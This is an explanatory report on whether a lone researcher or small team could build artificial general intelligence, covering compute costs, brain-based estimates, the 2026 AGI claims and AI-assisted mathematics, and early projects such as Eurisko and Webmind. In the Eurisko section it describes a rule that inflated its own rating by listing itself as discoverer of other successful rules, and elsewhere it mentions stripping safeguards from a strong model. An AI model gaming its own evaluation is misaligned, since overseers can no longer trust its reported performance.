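# Could a lone researcher or small team build artificial general intelligence? The record, the costs and the risks

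## What the small-team scenario says

In the small-team scenario, one researcher, or a group of perhaps thirty, builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a modest budget before any large company or government does. The hope is about as old as the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was for ten men to make a significant advance in two months. Roughly, the modern version is that the big laboratories spend billions of dollars on computing because they lack a few key ideas, and somebody outside them finds those ideas. The remaining work then needs little computing or engineering, and the rest of the world learns of the machine only once it exists. The scenario rests on four premises, about compute, ideas, labour and priority (the small team getting there first).

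### Some terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the disagreement matters a good deal later in this report. Here, the term means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training a model means adjusting those numbers, over an enormous number of examples, until the outputs are good. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Both take compute, which is an amount of calculation. Researchers count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. They measure the total work done in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time.

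A model's developer pays to train it once, before anyone can use it, and whoever runs it pays for each use. Someone who obtains a finished model therefore doesn't pay for training, and much of the confusion about small teams comes from forgetting this.

### First builders, followers and modifiers

"A small team built it" can describe three different achievements. A first builder creates a capability that nobody had before. A follower reproduces a capability that already exists elsewhere. A modifier changes a finished model by training it further or by adding software around it.

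AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing illustrate the first two. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Anthropic pioneered them with a test release in 2024, and Perplexity built a similar system in February 2026. Anthropic was the first builder and Perplexity a follower, though neither is a small team. A modifier, for example, would be a programmer who takes an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and trains it further on legal contracts.

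Added software alone can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the organisation ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The adapter produced this 37-point gain without any new training.

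Evidence about one of these roles is weak evidence about the others. A follower knows from the start that the system can be built, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. A follower can also read the first builder's papers, buy later and better chips, and sometimes train on the first builder's outputs. So we can't infer the cost of an original from the cost of a copy, or the reverse. The modifier's bill is even more misleading, because it leaves out the original training, which somebody else paid for. If a student spends $500 adapting a model and matches last year's best system on some test, that result cost $500 plus whatever the original developer spent.

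Someone who removes the safeguards from a strong model can do harm without having built artificial general intelligence or anything new.

### How small is small?

Thirty people is a reasonable upper limit for a small team, but it doesn't settle every case. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), counted 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. The count is rough, since people forget to update their profiles and a secretive company may prefer that they stay off the site, but it puts SSI within a few people of the limit.

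SSI had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced a further investment that press reports put at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, and that it expected the deal to multiply its computing tenfold within a year. SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy summarized its philosophy: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." In late August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested that a first product might be near.

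If SSI builds AGI, people will say that a small team did it, and by headcount they will be nearly right. But it would be no evidence that people without billions of dollars can build AGI. If anything, it would be evidence that building AGI takes a great deal of computing power.

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that became famous in early 2025, was lean compared with OpenAI, but it was never a handful of people with a modest budget. Its reputation for low costs rests on the few million dollars it reported for one final training run. The technical report on that model lists well over a hundred contributors, and a wealthy hedge fund backed the company.

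The scenario is mainly about one researcher with a rented machine, who is well equipped to modify existing models. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid price for a cloud machine with eight Nvidia H100s, for years the standard chip for training, at $47.757 an hour. That is about $1,150 a day, or $418,000 a year, so a well-paid engineer with savings could afford a few months. The eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to load and run a model with half a trillion parameters at one byte each.

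SSI and the lone renter both count as small, or nearly so, but their budgets differ by a factor of thousands. "Small team" is therefore a nearly useless description of what somebody can build, and headcount and budget have to be given separately.

### What a dollar buys

Budget matters mainly because it turns into compute, and the conversion is easy:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ hourly price of a chip) × 3,600 × usable operations per second

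The division gives hours of chip time, multiplying by 3,600 converts them to seconds, and the last term is the useful work the chip does per second. An H100 can in principle do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In real training runs, chips lose much of that capacity waiting for data or for each other, so 4×10^14 is a reasonable working figure. At $3 an hour, a dollar buys 1,200 seconds of chip time, or about 5×10^17 FLOP.

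Three dollars an hour is still a reasonable round figure for renting one H100 at the end of 2026, though slightly low. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which a seller of computing publishes and last updated in November, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. The table applies the formula to this price range.

| Price of one H100 for an hour | Where the price comes from | FLOP for $1 | FLOP for $1 million |
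|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Narahari, low end | 7.2×10^17 | 7.2×10^23 |
| $3.39 | Narahari, market median | 4.2×10^17 | 4.2×10^23 |
| $5.97 | IntuitionLabs, Amazon prepaid | 2.4×10^17 | 2.4×10^23 |
| $12.29 | Narahari, dearest listing | 1.2×10^17 | 1.2×10^23 |

So the choice of supplier alone changes the answer by a factor of six, which hardly matters when the question is whether AGI costs a thousand dollars or a billion.

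These prices can rise as well as fall, so a small team that waits for cheaper chips could wait a long time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand for AI services outpaced supply. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise may reflect a changing mix of listings, and newer chips do more work per hour. Nvidia's B200, one of the chips in that group, is a bit more than twice as fast as the H100 at the same precision. At $5.45 an hour and the same utilization, a dollar spent on a B200 would buy about 6×10^17 FLOP, close to the figure for the H100.

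The lone renter described earlier, who keeps Amazon's eight-chip machine busy for a year, gets about 10^23 FLOP. If SSI spent all of Nvidia's reported $5 billion on chip time at $3 an hour, it would get about 2.4×10^27 FLOP, some 24,000 times as much, with perhaps 33 times the staff.

At the frontier, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. A hundred thousand chips do in 42 minutes what eight of the same chips do in a year, and OpenAI's chips were newer than the H100. OpenAI has not published how long the run took, but at Sarı's median price, 100,000 of the newest chips would rent for $545,000 an hour, or close to $1.2 billion for three months. OpenAI surely doesn't pay the posted price, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

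The formula estimates the cost of a single successful training run. It leaves out salaries, data, the failed experiments that come before the run, and the cost of running the model afterwards. For a first builder, who doesn't yet know which experiments will fail, these omitted costs can exceed the cost of the training run.

### The claims of September 2026

At the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that future observers might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him making a stronger claim: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

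Brockman also hedged. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted just before the launch, he said AGI might have arrived with the previous model or might arrive with the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all."

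Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on X that AGI had arrived and noted that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. (An earlier post, which he deleted, had put the figure at 300,000.) The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which he plainly does. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts the post as at least Huang's third such declaration. In a March conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Huang had agreed that AGI existed, based on whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg credits that test to Huang, but Fortune (2026) had reported at the time that it was Fridman's.

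Neither man defined AGI in September, and existing definitions differ widely. Forlini paraphrases an earlier OpenAI definition as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the company's 2018 charter has "most" instead of "all", which is a far lower bar. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. Another common standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned such a standard into ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

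Some researchers think AGI was reached years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before the term was fashionable, disagrees. Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn from far less text than today's models, which consume the whole internet.

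The AGI Society, which has links to the field's conference and journal, made the most systematic attempt to check the claim. A week after the launch, it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus-Brundage list. Astra was strong in mathematics, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems. It was less impressive at extended practical work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Nobody had tested Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The Society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and ARC Prize cautions that a full score on its puzzles would not prove AGI.

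Outside evaluators raised a harsher doubt in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributing Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports this. But OpenAI's previous best model scored only 7.8% on the same benchmark, so even 62.7% is a very large jump.

If Brockman's claim is correct, the priority premise is already false, because a company with thousands of employees built AGI first, on its largest training run ever. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, the premise failed even earlier, since large organisations also built the first large language models. Bach's definition gives a small team the best chance. If AGI means a compact system that learns from little data, nobody has built one, and 100,000 GPUs may not be the right tool. Nobody has met the Marcus-Brundage list either, though the large laboratories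 are well ahead.

For most purposes, then, the main question is how soon small teams follow, and the public record makes them look closer than they are. A small team that catches up with the best model on sale is still behind the best model in existence, and only the large laboratory knows by how much. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society described it on 10 September.

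## The argument that little computing and few people would suffice

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson spent weeks debating the small-team scenario on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, thought that a small project could hit on the right design for a mind, and that the machine would improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. People later called this scenario the "brain in a box in a basement". Part of his evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Our brains have much the same parts as theirs and are only three or four times as large, and a few million years of evolution separate us, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He argued that if such a modest change in design made so much difference, design can matter far more than anything that builds up slowly.

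Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that ability comes mostly from content, the large stock of knowledge and methods that a mind or an economy accumulates, and that no single insight supplies it. Many groups produce and trade content, so a small team with a clever design would start out knowing little and face rivals who knew a great deal. Hanson praised Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common-sense facts into a computer, because its staff at least took knowledge seriously.

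Language models have since provided some evidence against both men's views. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, takes about a page to describe, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would have hoped. But a transformer is useless until it has been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and large companies paid for that training. On balance, the evidence favors Hanson. But it settles the matter only if language models lead to AGI, and people who now argue for small teams start by denying that they do.

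### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, made the fullest modern version of the argument in 2025. His example of AGI is a system that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Byrnes expects that language models will never do this, but that a different kind of algorithm, which learns the way the brain does, eventually will.

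Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and looks fairly similar throughout. He infers that it runs one general learning algorithm, which starts out more or less blank and learns vision, language or engineering as needed. The instructions for it have to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. With this same design, hardly altered since our ancestors lived on the savannah, people went on to invent farming and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

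Byrnes guesses that once someone finds the core, training a human-level system from scratch will take something like one consumer gaming GPU. Going from the first results that anyone finds impressive to superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field) would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. After that, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train one, so he expects little from regulation aimed at giant data centres. He thinks the discovery of the core is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

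For a small team to build AGI first in this way, four premises have to be true:

1. Compute: a small team can afford the computing needed to train AGI.
2. Ideas: what is missing is a few ideas that a few people could find.
3. Labour: once somebody has the ideas, little engineering and data work remains.
4. Priority: the small team gets there before any large organisation does.

### Compute

The argument that training would take little computing starts from the brain, the only general intelligence whose running requirements anyone can estimate without building it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) draws on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counts the electrical spikes that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 of these events every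 second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each event, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes narrows the count to between 10^13 and 10^14 events a second and allows 1 FLOP for each, for an upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second, which he calls very conservative. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do 8.3×10^13, slightly less than that bound.

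Byrnes thinks the bound is conservative because imitating a machine part by part takes far more computing than doing the same job directly. His best example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to copy its behaviour exactly. Programs that played the games well enough had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so exact copying took about 120 times the clock speed. Byrnes would divide the computing needed to simulate neurons by a similar factor, around 100.

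The computation needed to train a brain is the amount it uses per second multiplied by the number of seconds it spends learning. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10^24 FLOP. A GPU doing 10^14 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years, to match it. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates. The last column gives the cost of the same computation on H100s rented at $3 an hour, or about 5×10^17 FLOP per dollar.

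| Operations per second | Where the estimate comes from | FLOP over 10^9 seconds | Time on one GPU at 10^14 per second | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^17 | Median of 108 forecasters on the site Metaculus, for running an AGI | 3×10^26 | 95,000 years | $600 million |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 32,000 years | $200 million |
| 10^15 | Middle of Carlsmith's range | 10^24 | 320 years | $2 million |
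| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 32 years | $200,000 |
| 2×10^13 | Implied by Byrnes's training figure | 2×10^22 | 6 years | $40,000 |
| 10^12 | Byrnes's upper bound divided by 100 | 10^21 | 4 months | $2,000 |

Byrnes's training figure is a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. He has GPT-4 in mind, which took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so his figure is about 2×10^22 FLOP. That would take six years on a GPU doing 10^14 FLOP a second, or a little over a year and a half on an H100 at a realistic rate. His "one gaming GPU" is therefore an indication of scale more than a plan, and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At the same realistic rate, ten H100s would need closer to two months, which would still cost only about $40,000.

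A single gaming card would therefore be enough only if the brain's computation is near the bottom of the range. But a small team could afford the computing across much more of the range. At 10^15 operations a second, it would cost $2 million, which a small startup could raise, and a team funded like Safe Superintelligence could pay the amount in any row of the table.

The whole argument assumes that a machine would learn as efficiently as a child, which is its weakest point. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. He cites Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, as putting the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. If a brain-like AGI runs at 10^14 operations a second, a ratio of 20 means that training takes 6×10^22 FLOP and costs about $130,000. A ratio of 300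 million means about 10^30 FLOP and $2 trillion. Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the gap, except that different algorithms are different.

An explanation less favorable to the argument is that evolution did most of the training and a child only completes it. Byrnes replies that the genome is too small. He is right that the genome, at about 750 megabytes, can't list the settings of 10^14 synapses. But 750 megabytes is still a very large program, even if most of it concerns other things. The genome's size rules out a large inherited stock of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm is simple.

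A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that a gaming card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large solid blocks of numbers, whereas spikes in the brain are sparse and scattered. The RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so if each synaptic event needed a fresh byte, the card would manage about a hundredth of the 10^14 events a second it is supposed to match.

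Byrnes answered this objection by estimating that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. Then a reader reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized 9,000 books nearly word for word, and in June 2024 Byrnes revised his estimate to "under 100 gigabytes". An RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, may not have enough for that, but a modest rented machine with eight H100s has 640. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, thinks that training would need around 1,000 GPUs for reasons of memory. A thousand H100s at $3 an hour each cost $26 million a year, too much for a lone researcher but not for a funded team of ten.

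Byrnes gave 75% odds in 2023 that one gaming PC could run a human-level AGI, but his estimate was for the state of the art about three years after the method became widely known. The small-team scenario concerns the first version, which could need far more computing because nobody would have optimized it yet. Still, if somebody finds a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, a small amount of computing would probably be enough.

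### Ideas

The cortex shows that some algorithm can produce general intelligence, but not that a few people could find it. The standard doubt, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that if a far better approach existed, somebody would have found it by now, because so many people are competing for huge rewards in AI. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in lucrative technologies, but he offers wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as exceptions. Most of these are poor comparisons, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them.

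A stronger form of Christiano's point is that there should be crude versions of a powerful new method before anyone has the complete one, and if these are at all useful they will attract money and imitators. Byrnes answers that a crude brain-like system has to compete with language models, which already do so much that a half-working rival looks pointless. The past price of computing may also partly explain the delay. For most of AI's history, hardly anyone could afford a single training run on the scale of a human lifetime, so researchers could have had a promising algorithm and never found out.

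Readers who discussed the 2025 argument mostly disputed the idea that the core is simple. Several said that the brain is messy, so it seems odd to infer a simple algorithm from it. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers of the cortex do. Another reader suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a big predictive model of the world. In that case, part of the algorithm is already known, and AGI may turn out to be a language model with some extra parts. Several rival designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests either that scale matters more than clever design or that all of these designs share a limitation.

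There is little direct evidence for the simple core. No brain-like algorithm has done anything impressive yet. Byrnes's theory predicts this, but we'd see the same thing if no simple core existed.

A more practical problem is that a researcher with little compute may not recognize an important idea. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations from small models to measure the effect of each, they could explain less than a factor of 10. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested accounted for less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributes most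 of the gain to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. If the next big idea is like that, a researcher who tests it on one GPU may see almost no benefit and abandon it.

Scott Alexander estimates how soon a new idea might come in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is addressing people who think AI is nothing to worry about because language models can't become AGI. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain number of years has even odds of lasting as many again. In its usual form, the chance that something of age *a* survives another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*), so it has a 25% chance of ending within *a*/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen, which gives a 25% chance of an advance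 as important as deep learning within about five years. The rule is crude, and a new paradigm as important as the transformer might still fall short of AGI, but Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years doesn't look unreasonable by comparison.

### Labour

The third premise has less support than the others. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would learn to run a restaurant on the job, as a person does, so one design would replace thousands of separate engineering efforts. Somebody who thinks in terms of language models, he says, would instead collect emails and files from successful restaurants, train the model on them and perhaps build a simulated restaurant for practice. The next trade would then need another research project. He makes the same point about robots, since people learn to steer an unfamiliar one within hours without anyone redesigning their brains.

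Byrnes also expects that a system at human level will need little more work to go far beyond it. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation will keep them near the level of what people already know. A system that learns without imitating has to reach human level by itself, and whatever gets it there should carry it further. He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. He adds that those who expect slow progress need to explain what would keep a system near human level through hundreds of person-years of further work.

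Byrnes bases his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years on this argument, and he presents it as a guess. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that assumes language models lead to AGI, estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 100,000, which mainly shows how little anyone knows.

Byrnes also starts his estimate late, from the point when the new approach is already doing something impressive, and he grants that most of the work comes before that point. That work includes decades of neuroscience and machine learning, and he counts on some 100,000 neuroscience papers to help with whatever details remain. So his labour premise, if true, covers only the final stage, which a team of ten might well complete after thousands of other people had done the earlier work and published what they learned.

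The best objection is that language models have improved regularly through steady engineering by large staffs. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates under which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. He has since argued that it is somewhat misleading to credit this progress to many small improvements adding up to a huge one, and that whatever is true in that account depends on how much data and compute language models need. The results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since most of the small improvements they tested helped little. But they don't show that a brain-like system could do without many small improvements, which can't be measured because nobody has built such a system.

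### Priority

Even if the first three premises are true, a small team could lose the race, and Alexander thinks it would. He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody publishes a new paradigm in 2030, any large laboratory that wants to bet on it can quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. He expects the laboratories to have several candidates already.

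But the best argument on the other side also comes from Astral Codex Ten. While language models keep improving with scale, Alexander writes, the large laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms. That leaves unfashionable approaches to anyone willing to work on them. Byrnes adds that the laboratories may not recognise a new paradigm when they see it, just as an expert on aeroplanes, who has no use for a heat tile, would miss that somebody nearby was building a rocket. If the obscure version becomes superintelligent within a year, the large companies would have to notice it almost at once.

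So secrecy matters a great deal. A team that publishes its half-finished algorithm, as academics usually do, makes it available to people with 100,000 GPUs. Byrnes thinks that progress towards brain-like AGI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. This openness makes new ideas easier to discover, but it also makes it harder for inventors to keep them to themselves.

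Large laboratories might also use AI systems to find the missing idea before a small team does. They have the strongest models and can run many copies of them, which would give them an advantage if language models can do original research. Byrnes answered in 2025 that language models would help with research as programming tools and search engines do, but would not become researchers themselves. He added that he wasn't sure he even cared, because he worries about the period after the discovery, whoever makes it.

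In early 2026 Byrnes told an interviewer that the new coding agents had changed his mind slightly. He had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because they plainly keep improving in many respects, and he conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still expected a new paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, and he still thought that language models lacked something essential. People invented mathematics and science from nothing over thousands of years, each concept building on earlier ones. Byrnes doubted that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same, because what they learn while working stays in temporary working memory and doesn't change their weights. He declined to describe the better algorithm in detail because, he said, the world isn't ready for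 it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued that an idea can stay undiscovered even when the problem is famous and there is money for solving it. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had won the million-dollar prize for a proof. He wrote that somebody might have solved it if companies had been spending billions on it, but not necessarily. He added that the proof of such a hard problem need not be extraordinarily intricate, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

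On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, passed his checks, including one with a second, independently written checker. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the bodies behind Lean and its mathematics library also confirmed the proof.

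Part of Byrnes's argument still holds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was there to find for 167 years, and generations of brilliant people missed it. Forecasters also had little idea how close it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035 just before the announcement. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. These misses are a reason to doubt anyone who feels sure that a new AI paradigm is decades away.

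The proof is weaker evidence on whether hard problems have simple answers than it might seem. The first version was seventeen million lines long, but on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted one of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. The first solution to a problem can be far longer than the shortest one, and Alpöge expects much further simplification. Perhaps AGI will also start with a bloated version that somebody later simplifies. That would fit Byrnes's belief in a simple core but would be bad for the small team, because whoever can afford the bloated version would get there first.

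The proof counts most against his claim that language models would be mere research tools. Alpöge chose the direction and spotted the two ideas to combine, but he wrote in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Software that does this is much more than a search engine, and large companies own the best of it. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had expected AI to come from a small project, compared the news to "a private company" announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He thinks the methods should extend to anything that can be tested definitively, including making AI better at making AI.

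That extension is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow. A computer can check a proof line by line, whereas testing a new learning algorithm requires experiments, some of which may be large. Byrnes can also object that the proof, though brilliant, drew on a vast body of existing written mathematics. His sealed box is still untested, but he can no longer comfortably assume that a human will find the next paradigm.

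Until we know how much computing the proof took, we can infer almost nothing from it about what an outsider could afford, even though one man and a piece of software did most of the work. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) objects that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and hasn't disclosed how much of them he used.

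An outsider, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade, without AI, and had shown other mathematicians a draft months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft runs to some 940 pages, and he says it is far from ready. If it holds up, one person did find the missing idea alone, although a large company's AI still finished first.

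## Small projects that set out to build AGI, 1956 to 2026

Byrnes's version of the argument is recent, but small teams have been trying to build AGI for decades, and none has succeeded. Some promised less than people remember, and one abandoned its plan because its founder decided it was dangerous. The most prominent recent project has set itself a deadline of 2030.

### Dartmouth and Eurisko

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal in August 1955. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, about $160,000 in today's money, and got roughly half. The proposal listed seven problems, including language, neural networks and self-improvement, and predicted a significant advance on one or more of them. People often misremember it as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer, but even the actual prediction was too hopeful.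 The most impressive program at the workshop was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written it before the workshop began.

The famous failed forecasts came later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men were forecasting for the whole field, which had generous military funding by then, and neither said that his own group would do it cheaply. Their mistakes are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they aren't evidence about how large a team needs to be.

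Douglas Lenat came closer to trying it alone. At Stanford in the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that rediscovered prime numbers and other known mathematics by following rules of thumb about what was interesting. After a while it stopped finding anything good. Lenat thought it needed new rules of thumb, so he wrote Eurisko, which could use its rules to change the rules themselves. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller. The fleet was a swarm of slow, heavily armoured ships that no experienced player would have chosen, and it won. Lenat won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the game's rules. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

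Eurisko stalled as well. One of its rules raised its own rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other successful rules. Lenat concluded that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. In 1984 he started Cyc to supply that knowledge, and a large staff worked on it for decades. He had never promised AGI by a certain date, but Eurisko belongs in this section because it was the first serious attempt by one person to write a program that improves itself.

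### Webmind

The mathematician Ben Goertzel has pursued AGI outside the big laboratories for longer than almost anyone else, refining a single design since about 1996. The design combines separate programs for logic, learning, memory and attention that share one store of knowledge. Goertzel hopes the programs will help each other when one gets stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy.

Goertzel and a group of friends founded Webmind in 1997, during the dot-com boom. He has put its AI team at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at the peak, and later at 45. The whole company had perhaps 130 employees. The AI team alone was well over the thirty-person limit for a small team. By Goertzel's account, the team turned a promising but incomplete idea into a detailed software design and wrote a large part of the code.

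They also built products to sell, including the Market Predictor, which forecast financial markets and was running a small hedge fund by 2001. When Webmind announced that it would probably go bankrupt, it said the program was making a healthy profit in a falling market but had not helped the company raise money. An overseas media firm had promised a multimillion-dollar investment, then cancelled it while the two sides were arranging the wire transfer.

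Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that, rationally speaking, bankruptcy had been "a clear and present danger", but he didn't conclude that the design was wrong. The core of the research team kept working and looked for money to finish the program.

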